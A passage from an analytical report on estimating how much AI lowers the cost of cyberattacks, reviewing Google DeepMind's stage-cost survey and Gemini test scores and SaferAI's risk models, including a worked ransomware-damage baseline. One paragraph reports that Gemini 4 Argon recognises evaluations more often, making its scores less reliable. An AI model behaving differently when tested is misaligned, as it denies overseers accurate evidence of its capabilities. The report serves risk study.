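Reducing the resources an attack requires leads to more attacks only when a lack of resources limits attackers. A ransomware gang with a limited staff might well attack twice as many companies if each attack took half as long. An intelligence agency that wants to break into one particular ministry has no reason to carry out more attacks just because each one takes less time.

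The results also depend on using a typical Google expert as the hypothetical attacker. An amateur may be unable to write the malware for a complex attack, however long they try. AI that wrote it for them would create a new attacker, but the framework would count only the days it saved an expert. The framework therefore probably understates how much AI helps unskilled people.

The survey also leaves out failed attempts, since the experts estimated what it would take to reproduce attacks that had already worked. If the 72-day attack succeeds one time in four and failures take as long as successes, each success takes 288 days on average. An AI that raised the success rate to one in two would reduce this to 144 days, the same saving as shortening each attempt to 36 days.

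The ranking of stages can reverse when attackers reuse their tools. Suppose the 40-day weaponization stage produces malware that works on ten victims, while the other stages together take 32 days per victim. The campaign takes 360 days. Cutting weaponization to four days saves only 10% of that time, whereas eliminating the three shortest stages saves 120 days, or 33%. Weaponization may therefore be the best stage to watch in a single expensive operation but a poor one in a campaign against thousands of small businesses.

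Relative cost is therefore a reasonable guide to which skills developers should test when they are worried about a skilled team that lacks time or staff, but a poor way to compare the risk of different kinds of attack. The estimates also need caution because they come from ten people at one company, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and depend on context. The finding that preparing the tools is often the hard part is at least plausible, and exploit development is also the bottleneck in GovAI's worm model.

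### Results for later Gemini models

Google DeepMind later used this work in deciding how to release its AI. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cyber level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that may soon reach the critical level.

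Google at first used the new "key skills" benchmark alongside several general hacking tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI developers' safety tests, Google used the general tests mainly to measure how well its AI could act alone, and the benchmark to measure how much the AI could help attackers. Google later dropped the general tests because they added little information.

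Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the cost estimates inform the decision. As in the original survey, one or two experts estimated the cost of each stage of past attacks. The company then estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, and used the results to interpret its tests and judge how well its safeguards worked. The report does not include the automation estimates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Google thinks Gemini would save an attacker.

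The report includes test scores. Google DeepMind concentrated on the 12 hard challenges in the original set of 50 and added 13 more realistic ones that each require several stages of an attack. For instance, the AI might have to study a target, break into one machine, map the network and then break into another.

| AI model | Original hard challenges solved | New multi-stage challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
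| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental (March 2025) | 1 of 12 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 models (2025) | 6 of 12 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro reached it too, but Google DeepMind judged the model to be still below the critical level, partly because it could not complete any of the new challenges. In two of its 11 successes on the original challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

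The rise from one to 11 overstates the improvement in the AI itself. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave newer models more attempts. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with 10 to 30 for the 2.0 models. An AI with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges the scores are not strictly comparable and says it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately.

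Whether one success in 75 attempts is useful depends on the stage of the attack. A criminal developing malware on their own computer can discard the failures, but any failed attempt inside a victim's network might alert the defenders.

The score of zero on the new challenges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because counting only complete attacks mostly measures whether AI can work alone, while Google DeepMind's cyber risk model is about cost. In the earlier example, an AI that did 90% of the 40-day stage and then got stuck would score zero, but it would halve the cost for an attacker who could do the rest. Partial results for each stage would measure cost collapse better than the end-to-end score.

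Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) places the model, like Gemini 3 Pro, above the alert threshold but below the critical level. That changed in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which says the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1, meaning the model without safeguards. The company says it has added safeguards in response.

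This wording does not establish that Argon has reached the critical level or how much it would reduce an attacker's costs. Zvi complains that the report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. He also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. If an AI behaves differently during tests, its scores are a less reliable guide to what attackers could do with it.

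### Other developers

No other AI developer appears to have published estimates of attack costs by stage. The Frontier Model Forum encourages its member companies to identify the most difficult stages of an attack and consider how AI could reduce the labour or cost involved. OpenAI's definition of its "High" level for cybersecurity refers to removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", but does not specify how much those bottlenecks cost or how large a reduction would count.

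Developers do publish test results. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes tests that the company ran with Pattern Labs, which also supplied Google's challenges. The tests ranged from single hacking problems to attacks on complex simulated networks. Claude Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach after a failure, which had been one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's main weaknesses. These results are useful evidence of what the AI can do, but they don't include a cost for each attack stage, so readers can't use them to work out how much cheaper an attack would become or to check Google's estimates independently.

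## SaferAI's nine attack scenarios and the structure of its models

SaferAI's researchers estimated each attack stage's probability of success rather than its cost, which Google DeepMind's experts had estimated. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that a probability always has an explicit definition, whereas a cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which someone has to convert into a single unit. Probabilities also fit directly into the risk equation, so the models can estimate victims' losses in dollars.

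*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues work in six steps:

1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors of the risk equation, and break the probability of success into tactics.
3. Estimate every factor at baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system, such as benchmark scores, from which to infer the factors.
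5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score. Most of these are simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists.
6. Combine the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation.

The choices made in the first two steps limit what the models can represent, however good the later estimates are.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

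The researchers considered five features of an attack: the attacker, the target, the type of attack (the vector), the attacker's intent and the target's defences. They kept the first three, because the target largely determines the defences, and the attacker and vector together determine the intent.

SaferAI used RAND's five levels of operational capacity to categorise actors. It sorted critical sectors from American and British government lists into four groups of targets: organisations with a lot of money or data, organisations that interest foreign spies, infrastructure that relies on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. It based its vectors on Google DeepMind's seven attack types. Some of these describe only part of an attack, so SaferAI worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete attacks such as ransomware and industrial sabotage.

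In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of actor, target and vector, and narrowed them down with four filters. They favoured attacks with a long history, such as ransomware against companies, and removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a real difference to the success rate, the number of attacks or the kind of victim attackers could reach. Finally, they removed near-duplicates.

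| # | Scenario | Attacker | Target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 phishing | An amateur | Small or medium-sized businesses, regional banks | Gets into a mailbox by phishing and changes the payment details on a real invoice |
| 2 | OC2 data breach | One to three people | Data-rich organisations such as clinics, law firms and schools | Buys stolen passwords, copies private data and demands money not to publish it |
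| 3 | OC2 access broker | One to three people | Small or medium-sized businesses | Uses phishing to install password-stealing malware, then sells the passwords |
| 4 | OC3 denial of service | Criminal syndicate | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Overwhelms a service for hours or days, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 ransomware, smaller company | Syndicate of about ten | Company with 75–250 employees | Breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing application, steals data and encrypts files |
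| 6 | OC3 ransomware, large company | Syndicate of about ten | Company with hundreds to a few thousand employees | Same as scenario 5 |
| 7 | OC4 small infrastructure | Leading state-level hacking unit | Regional electricity distributor | Moves from office computers to control systems and causes a power cut |
| 8 | OC4 large infrastructure | Leading state-level hacking unit | Electricity company serving several US states | Same as scenario 7, on a larger scale |
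| 9 | OC5 espionage | A top state's highest-priority unit | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steals designs using malware that keeps rewriting its own code |

Like Google DeepMind's seven attack types, the nine scenarios are a poor sample of cybercrime as a whole because the researchers favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. Six of the nine targets belong to the group with money or data, and none belongs to transport or emergency services. The researchers also preferred attacks with a long history, so the sample is biased against new ones, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars with AI-powered worms, an example Murray and colleagues give. They defend this bias on the grounds that new attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, so the defence applies only until around the end of 2026.

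All nine models measure harm in dollars. This works well for a redirected invoice, which has an exact value, but less well for the espionage scenario, where the stolen weapons designs are very hard to price.

### Why two pairs differ in the size of the target

Scenarios 5 and 6 describe the same kind of gang attacking companies of different sizes, and scenarios 7 and 8 do the same for electricity companies. Murray and colleagues designed the pairs to explore whether AI lowers barriers to entry, letting attackers take on larger, better-defended victims. If it does, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks should grow faster in the large-target model than in the small-target one.

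The scenarios in a pair differ in more than company size, because the larger company also has more mature security and the gang expects a ransom of about $1 million instead of $100,000. Each scenario also has its own network, and nothing links the number of attackers in one to the number in the other. If AI led a gang to switch from small companies to large ones, the number of attackers should fall in scenario 5 and rise in scenario 6, but the models include this switch only if the experts consider it when estimating each number.

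The approach doesn't work for attacks that nobody attempts today. The researchers give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it by an uplift ratio still gives zero. Modelers would instead have to justify an absolute number of future attackers without any past cases.

### The parts of the network

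Each scenario has its own Bayesian network, and all nine share the same basic layout.

| Node | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI can complete | Nothing (the user sets it) |
| Number of attackers | A count | A benchmark score |
| Attempts per attacker per year | A count | A benchmark score |
| Each tactic | Success or failure | The previous tactic and a benchmark score |
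| Damage per success | Dollars | A benchmark score |
| Expected annual damage | Dollars | The four factors of the risk equation |

The benchmark score is a root node, meaning no arrows point to it. The networks use two benchmarks, and each factor depends on the one the researchers considered more relevant. Users can enter a single score, or they can spread the probability over several scores if they are unsure how capable the AI is or if different attackers use different systems.

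The networks have no node for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because people still get around the safeguards on leading systems. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access. The factor should apply only to the uplift, because attackers who can't use the AI can still attack without it. Suppose expected annual damage is $1 million at baseline and $3.5 million with AI. Safeguards that kept the AI from half of the attackers would reduce the total to about $2.25 million. Applying the factor to all of the damage would wrongly give $1.75 million.

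### Why each step depends only on the one before

The networks treat every tactic as a success or a failure, and an attack succeeds only if all its tactics do. For three tactics, the general rule of probability is

**P(all succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂)**

Here s₁ means that the first tactic succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given". The third term is therefore the chance that the third tactic succeeds, given that the first two did. In an attack with ten tactics, the last term would depend on nine earlier successes. Murray and colleagues simplify this by making each term depend only on the previous tactic and the benchmark score, B:

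**P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)**

This loses no accuracy if the tactics form a strict sequence. Anyone who has completed the second tactic must have completed the first, so "completed the second" and "completed the first two" describe the same attackers. Suppose 1,000 intruders have a foothold in a company's systems. Of these, 400 gain higher permissions, 200 of the 400 map the network, and 150 of the 200 spread to other machines. The chances are 40%, 50% and 75%, and their product is 15%, which matches the 150 of the 1,000 intruders who completed all three tactics.

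The researchers justify the shortcut by pointing out that the attack fails if any tactic fails, but the shortcut also requires that nobody can complete a later tactic after failing an earlier one. Real intruders can sometimes map part of a network without higher permissions. Suppose another 200 intruders do this, and 50 of them then spread. In total, 400 intruders have mapped the network and 200 of those have spread, so the chance of spreading after mapping is 50%. The formula gives 40% × 50% × 50% = 10%, although 15% of the intruders still complete all three tactics.

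This error disappears if experts read "given that the previous tactic succeeded" as "given that everything has gone to plan so far", as many people naturally would. A much larger error arises if they ignore the condition. Suppose half of all companies are careless and let an attacker through each step 80% of the time, while the other half are careful and do so 20% of the time. The average for each step is 50%. An expert who gave 50% for each of ten steps would conclude that 0.1% of attacks succeed. The true figure is about 5.4%, because attackers who get past the first few steps are nearly always inside careless companies, where their chance of passing each later step is still close to 80%.

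A node for the victim's defences, with arrows to every tactic, would capture this pattern. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes how to add such a common cause, but in the cyber models the tactics' only shared causes are the benchmark scores. Experts therefore have to account for the victim's defences in their heads.

### Splitting a tactic into techniques

Some tactics can be achieved through several techniques, which the networks can combine in three ways. The table shows the results for two techniques, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 40%.

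| Rule | Meaning | Chance that the tactic succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques have to work | 12% |
| OR | The attacker can try both, and one success is enough | 58% |
| CHOICE | One success is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 30% to 40% |

The formula for OR is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The subtraction prevents cases in which both techniques work from counting twice. OR applies, for example, when an attacker can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. For CHOICE, Murray and colleagues describe a thief who can send data out over the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but can't risk trying both. The result for CHOICE depends on how often attackers choose each option.

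The OR formula assumes that the two techniques succeed or fail independently. If the same security team tends to stop both, the true chance could be as low as 40%, because the second technique would mostly work in cases where the first already had.

Murray and colleagues split a tactic into techniques only if AI is likely to help with those techniques to different degrees, and they include only the essential ones. They don't split tactics that nearly always succeed, since the extra detail would barely change the result. They also avoid splitting a tactic when the attackers' methods are unknown, as is common with state hackers.

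### Why the researchers did not build full attack trees

A more detailed alternative is an attack tree, which maps the different series of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. Murray and colleagues rejected this method because it would have required choosing one specific computer network to represent every company of a certain type, and AI may help attackers more in some networks than in others. There is also little data on attacks against any particular network design, and a full tree would need an impractical number of expert estimates. Even without one, the ransomware model for smaller companies required 50 estimates from each expert.

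The researchers kept the AND and OR rules from fault trees, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. But they asked broad questions, such as whether the attacker gets in at all, instead of mapping every possible route.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that a broad question, such as how likely an attacker is to get in, lets experts draw on everything they know about how attackers do it, including methods that the modellers would have left out. With narrow questions, each expert may picture a different method, and the combined answers may not describe any real attack. But narrow questions are usually easier to answer and closer to what benchmarks test, and they make it easier to see which steps AI affects. Using the 14 MITRE tactics is a compromise between broad and narrow questions.

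### Tactics that always succeed or are left out

Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack. The ransomware model for smaller companies has 11 of the 14 tactics, leaving out persistence, defense evasion and credential access.

The model leaves out defense evasion because its other estimates already include the chance of getting caught. Suppose malicious code runs successfully 60% of the time, and every failure happens because security software blocks it. Adding a defense evasion step with a 60% chance of success would count the same blocking twice and lower the combined chance to 36%. Credential access is left out for a similar reason, since stealing passwords is one way to gain higher permissions, which the model already includes.

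In some models, the researchers set the probability of success for reconnaissance and resource development to 100%. An attack that never gets past preparation doesn't count as an attempt, so these failures reduce the number of attempts instead of the success rate. In the access-broker model, this also means that every remaining probability refers to a single victim. A broker prepares one phishing campaign and sends it to hundreds or thousands of people, but the later steps happen to one victim at a time.

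These choices prevent double counting but make it harder to see where AI helps. If AI improves an attacker's research on a target, the benefit appears only as a higher chance of success at a later step, and only if the expert estimating that step remembers to include it. In SaferAI's ransomware model, AI's help with avoiding detection could appear under execution, lateral movement or several other tactics, but not as a separate tactic. Any ranking of tactics by AI uplift therefore partly reflects where the modellers decided to count each effect.

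Murray and colleagues left out persistence because a fast attacker can do without it, although one security company found it in 82% of the ransomware attacks it observed in 2022. They acknowledge that a model made up only of necessary steps cannot represent something that improves an attacker's chances without being essential.

### What the network cannot be used for

SaferAI's networks contain too few estimates to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. The experts estimated how often each tactic succeeds after the previous one has succeeded. They did not estimate what happens after a failure, because a failure ends the attack in the model. Murray and colleagues therefore warn against using the networks to calculate, for instance, the chance that one tactic succeeded given that another did. A company that discovered an intruder copying files could not use the network to work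 out how the intruder had probably got that far. The networks are built to calculate the overall chance of success, and the researchers accept the other limits so that they can ask experts fewer questions.

### When an attack only partly succeeds

Even the overall chance of success is accurate only if every included step is necessary, which is doubtful in the ransomware scenarios. These scenarios involve double extortion, in which a gang both steals a company's data and encrypts its files. The model for smaller companies counts an attack as successful only if both steps succeed, and otherwise assigns it no damage. But a gang that steals the data and fails to encrypt anything can still threaten to publish it, and Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p increasingly relies on theft alone.

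This can distort the uplift as well as the baseline. Suppose that gangs with control of a company's network succeed at theft 60% of the time and at encryption 50% of the time, independently, and that AI raises both rates to 80%.

| What counts as success | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theft and encryption | 30% | 64% | 2.1 |
| At least one | 80% | 96% | 1.2 |

Requiring both makes attackers look much less successful without AI and makes AI look much more useful. The difference in damage would be smaller, since an attack that only half works probably costs the victim less. The only theft-and-extortion scenario among the nine involves smaller OC2 groups that buy access, which weakens the case for leaving theft-only attacks to a separate model.

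A single tactic can also partly succeed. An expert who reviewed the ransomware estimates for the methodology paper commented that extortionists often need only about 60% of the data they wanted. An expert who counted that as a success would give a higher probability than one who expected the gang to get everything. A clumsy break-in may succeed but leave traces that make later steps harder, and this effect is lost if the model records only success or failure.

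### Repeated steps and other routes

An intruder may need to move between machines several times, but the network has only one node for lateral movement, so experts have to give a single probability that covers every move. If an attack takes five moves and each succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time. If the first move succeeds 90% of the time and the same method then works 99% of the time, all five succeed 86% of the time. Two experts who agree about how hard each new kind of move is could still give very different answers if they imagine different numbers of moves or different amounts of reuse. Murray and colleagues accept that this makes the question harder and may make the answers worse.

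Attackers can also switch to another plan when their first one fails. The methodology paper has a formula for this. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

**1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)**

where each P is the chance that one complete route works. An attacker with a 10% chance on the main route and 5% on each of two others succeeds about 19% of the time, almost twice as often as on the main route alone. The published cyber models leave out multiple routes for simplicity. Murray and colleagues also leave out the "leak" term that modellers normally add for routes they haven't thought of, although they don't claim to have included them all.

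This omission may matter little for a skilled human team if the experts already allow for changes of plan within each tactic. It matters more if AI makes it very easy to try another route. Much of AI's benefit would then come from further attempts to reach the same goal, which a model with a single route can represent only through the experts' judgement.

### Crimes that several groups share

The risk equation works best when the same people carry out the whole attack, but cybercriminals often divide the work. The broker in scenario 3, for example, steals passwords and sells them to other criminals. When the passwords are sold, the victim has lost little more than the cost of removing the malware. Most of the damage comes later, if a buyer uses the passwords for another attack.

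Murray and colleagues modelled the broker's part in detail, including the number of brokers, their campaigns and the chance of installing the malware. They made only rough assumptions about how often buyers use stolen passwords in successful ransomware attacks and what those attacks cost. Their estimate of total damage is therefore less detailed for the buyers' half of the crime, which does more harm. It also leaves out everything else buyers might do with the passwords, such as spying.

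The researchers suggest connecting the models, so that the broker model's output feeds into a ransomware model. This would also help capture how AI's effects spread through a criminal market. If AI helped brokers steal twice as many passwords, the price would probably fall, and groups like the one in scenario 2, which buys access, could afford more attacks. At present the models are separate, so the increase in attacks would appear only if the experts estimating scenario 2 considered how AI was helping the brokers.

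## A worked model: ransomware against a mid-sized company

The December 2025 report sets out one of the nine baselines in full, the one for scenario 5, ransomware against a smaller company. Murray and colleagues give the source or reasoning behind almost every number, so readers can redo the calculation and change the parts they doubt.

The attackers are a gang of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. They are affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger group, the operator, in return for about 20% of each ransom. Their victims have annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million and reasonable basic security. The gang gets in through a software flaw and uses double extortion, meaning both theft and encryption. The researchers estimate the baseline damage as

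**10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year**

### Where the ten gangs come from

Nobody has a list of ransomware gangs, so the researchers started with a rough total and narrowed it down.

| Group | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All ransomware affiliates | Three large operators with 150 each, five others with 50 each | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | One-third of affiliates | About 200 |
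| Gangs that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Gangs that use double extortion | 40% | 32 |
| Gangs that break in through software flaws | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these assumptions have better support than others. The 40% for company size is close to the 39% of ransomware victims in one count that had revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The 29% comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, and the one-third has no source.

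The starting total may also be too low. Murray and colleagues estimate about 80 operators but count the affiliates of only eight. If the other 72 had five affiliates each, the total would be 1,060, and every later number would rise by about half.

In the last filter, the researchers also treat a share of attacks as a share of gangs. Sophos found that attackers got in through software flaws at 29% of victims, and the researchers take this to mean that 29% of gangs use flaws in every attack. If all 32 gangs instead used flaws in 29% of their attacks, the scenario would have 32 attackers making 58 attempts each. The damage would be about the same, but the number of attackers, one of the quantities AI is supposed to change, would be three times as large.

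The researchers put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs. They got the low end by making three of the shares small and the high end by making all three large. That exaggerates the uncertainty about the shares, since all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. But they used a total of 700 affiliates for both ends, so the range leaves out any uncertainty about that total.

### How many attacks a gang attempts

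An attempt begins when the gang tries to exploit a flaw it has already found at a particular company. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers think work as affiliates. That source probably used a broader definition that included every scan or phishing email.

Murray and colleagues made three estimates of their own:

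- **Working time: 150 a year.** Half of all attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten. The average is 4.25 person-days, which the researchers round up to five. Six members working full time could manage six attempts a week, but the researchers halve this because a small gang would struggle to run so many attacks at once.
- **Past attacks: 350 a year.** Records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. With a 10% success rate, that takes about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a gang of ten.
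- **Steady income: 400 a year.** A gang might need one ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 12 ransoms take 400 attempts.

They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate, with a range of 75 to 500.

The second and third estimates assume a 10% success rate, but the model's own rate is 6.4%. Using that rate raises them to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range. A gang that makes 200 attempts at that rate gets fewer than four ransoms a year, far short of one a month.

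The second estimate has another problem, which pushes it in the opposite direction. It relies partly on LockBit, which had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers treat that as three per person. When they counted gangs, however, an affiliate could be a group of ten, and their 700 affiliates contain about 3,000 people, or just over four each. If an affiliate of that average size has three victims a year, a gang of ten would have about seven, which takes roughly 110 attempts at a 6.4% success rate. The researchers also cite two convicted LockBit members who each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. These cases support the higher figure of three per person, but prosecutors probably concentrate on unusually active criminals.

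The same method gives from 110 to 550 attempts, depending on how one reads the records. The choice of 200 is reasonable, but it is based mostly on a guess about how a gang spends its time.

### From 2,000 attempts to 128 successful attacks

Ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. The model sets the probability of success at 100% for preparation and assigns a probability to each of the other nine tactics.

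| Tactic | Most likely value | Range | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | 1,200 |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | 600 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | 420 |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | 357 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | 232 |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | 209 |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | 188 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 160 |
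| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 60–90% | 128 |

The nine probabilities multiply to about 6.4%. Victims pay the ransom 30% of the time (range 15% to 50%), so about 38 of the 128 pay.

More than two-thirds of the attempts end at the first two tactics, where the evidence is weakest. The researchers found no figures for how often exploits of this kind work. For execution, they chose 50% with a very wide range, reasoning that about half of companies have advanced monitoring software, that many have too few staff to respond to its alerts, and that skilled attackers can get past ordinary antivirus software. They had somewhat better data for encryption, including a report that 58% of backups fail when a company tries to restore them.

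The baseline probabilities also limit how much AI could help attackers. AI can at most double the success rate of a tactic that works 50% of the time, and it can improve one that works 90% of the time by at most 11%. Even an AI that made all nine tactics certain to succeed would raise the number of successful attacks only about 16-fold. If the execution tactic really works 80% of the time, AI can improve it much less than the model implies.

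The table also shows that in 32 of the 160 cases in which the gang steals the data, it fails to encrypt the files. The model assigns no damage to these cases. At the average recovery cost the researchers use, these cases would add about $21 million a year.

### Victims who refuse to pay

The model divides the damage from a successful attack into the ransom and the cost of recovery. The researchers estimate an average ransom payment of $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, so the ransom averages $165,000 per successful attack. The recovery cost is $650,000, which includes downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business. The model applies this cost to every technically successful attack, whether or not the victim pays the ransom.

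| | Victims | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | 38 | $550,000 | $21 million |
| Recovery, victims who pay | 38 | $650,000 | $25 million |
| Recovery, victims who refuse | 89 | $650,000 | $58 million |
| Total | 128 | | $104 million |

The total is slightly higher than the published $102 million because the researchers rounded the damage per attack down to $0.8 million. Victims who refuse to pay account for more than half of the total. If the model had treated payment as a tenth step required for an attack to count, the total would have been only $46 million.

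Counting victims who do not pay is right, since a company with encrypted files suffers either way. But the model uses the same recovery cost for both groups, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who pays may get a key that makes recovery cheaper. They use a single average because the Sophos survey already mixes companies that paid with companies that did not.

Companies in the survey reported on their most significant ransomware attack, so the average recovery cost is probably too high. The average also varies a lot from year to year. It was $638,000 for companies with 100 to 250 employees in the 2025 survey, and $1.5 million for companies with $10 million to $50 million in revenue in the 2024 survey.

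The ransom estimate is even less direct. Sophos reported an average payment of about $106,000 for companies in this revenue range. The researchers treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean demand to the median demand in an earlier survey. Yet they describe the gang as hoping for an average of around $100,000. The choice makes little difference to the total, which would still be $87 million with an average ransom of $106,000, because recovery makes up four-fifths of the damage.

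### Two checks and what they can detect

Murray and colleagues checked their result in two ways. First, they calculated that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member, which falls to perhaps $150,000 after costs. That is plausible compared with the roughly $30,000 they assume a cybersecurity professional earns in Russia.

Second, they compared the result with global ransom payments. The ten gangs have 100 of the estimated 3,000 affiliates. If all 3,000 earned as much per person as these 100, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024.

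This supports the $550,000 ransom, since an average of $106,000 would imply only about $120 million worldwide. But the check wouldn't reveal a mistake in the number of gangs. If there were 20 gangs instead of 10, they would contain twice as many people and earn twice as much, so the worldwide estimate would stay the same. Neither check tests the recovery cost, which is most of the damage.

The number of victims gives a better test of the model's estimate of attacks. Ransomware groups claimed roughly 600 to 800 attacks a month in early 2025, a rate of about 8,400 a year. Applying the model's shares for company size, double extortion and software flaws leaves about 390 attacks a year. Ten-person gangs contain two-thirds of the people, so they would account for about 260 of those attacks, twice the model's 128. Criminals' claims are a poor source, but the comparison suggests that the model's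 estimate is the right order of magnitude and may be somewhat low.

### How much the total depends on each assumption

The 40% share for double extortion is the most questionable. Murray and colleagues call the evidence unclear and say they chose this figure because it was the most directly usable. Three security companies reported data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases, although another source found theft in only 30% of attacks that involved encryption.

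Some gangs steal data without encrypting anything, so data theft doesn't always mean double extortion. But 96% and 40% can both be right only if more than half of all ransomware cases are theft alone. The source of the 40% is also ambiguous. It reports a second extortion method in 40.9% of attacks, three threats in 30.4% and four in another 7.2%. If these groups don't overlap, 78.5% of attacks involved more than one threat.

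The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as in the model | | | $104 million |
| Share of gangs using double extortion | 40% | 83% to 96% | $216–250 million |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 110 to 550 | $57–287 million |
| Technical success rate | 6.4% | 10% | $163 million |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $1.5 million | $213 million |
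| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10–417 million |

The number of gangs affects the total most because its range is so wide. Using the higher double-extortion figures would at least double the total.

Mistakes of this kind affect the dollar figures much more than the uplift. If there are 20 gangs without AI instead of ten, and AI increases the number by a fifth in either case, the ratio is the same. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how many times AI multiplies the damage than for estimating the damage in dollars.

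### Turning single values into distributions

Murray and colleagues calculated the $102 million by multiplying the most likely values, without running a simulation. For the full model, they turned each value and its range into a probability distribution.

They fit a beta distribution to each probability. This is a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1, so the simulation can never draw an impossible value such as 110%. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is

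**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

The computer calculates the *a* and *b* that fit the curve most closely to the expert's range. For the number of gangs, the most likely value is 10, and there should be a 5% chance of more than 40. A curve from 0 to 70 with its peak at 10 comes close. Its mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18, which is nearly twice the most likely value because the number of gangs can't fall far below 10 but could be much higher.

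Fitting similar curves to the other baseline ranges gives approximately these results:

| Factor | Most likely value | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 270 |
| Technical success rate | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $1.07 million |
| Total | $104 million | $245 million |

The mean success rate is lower than 6.4% because the ranges for several tactics extend further down than up. The other three factors together raise expected damage by more than this lowers it. Expected annual damage is an average, so the baseline under these fits is closer to $245 million than to the published $102 million.

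Murray and colleagues ask for most likely values because research on expert judgement has found that people estimate them more accurately than averages. They also warn that combining most likely values directly is "statistically unsound", and this warning applies to their own $102 million figure.

The simulation includes AI by making 100,000 draws, each using the distributions of one randomly chosen expert. The resulting distribution mixes the experts' views and can have several peaks if they disagree strongly.

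The ranges describe uncertainty about averages. For example, the $300,000 to $1.5 million range for recovery costs covers what the average victim might lose, and an individual company could lose much more. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say using averages probably makes the total too low if a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

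### The same calculation with AI

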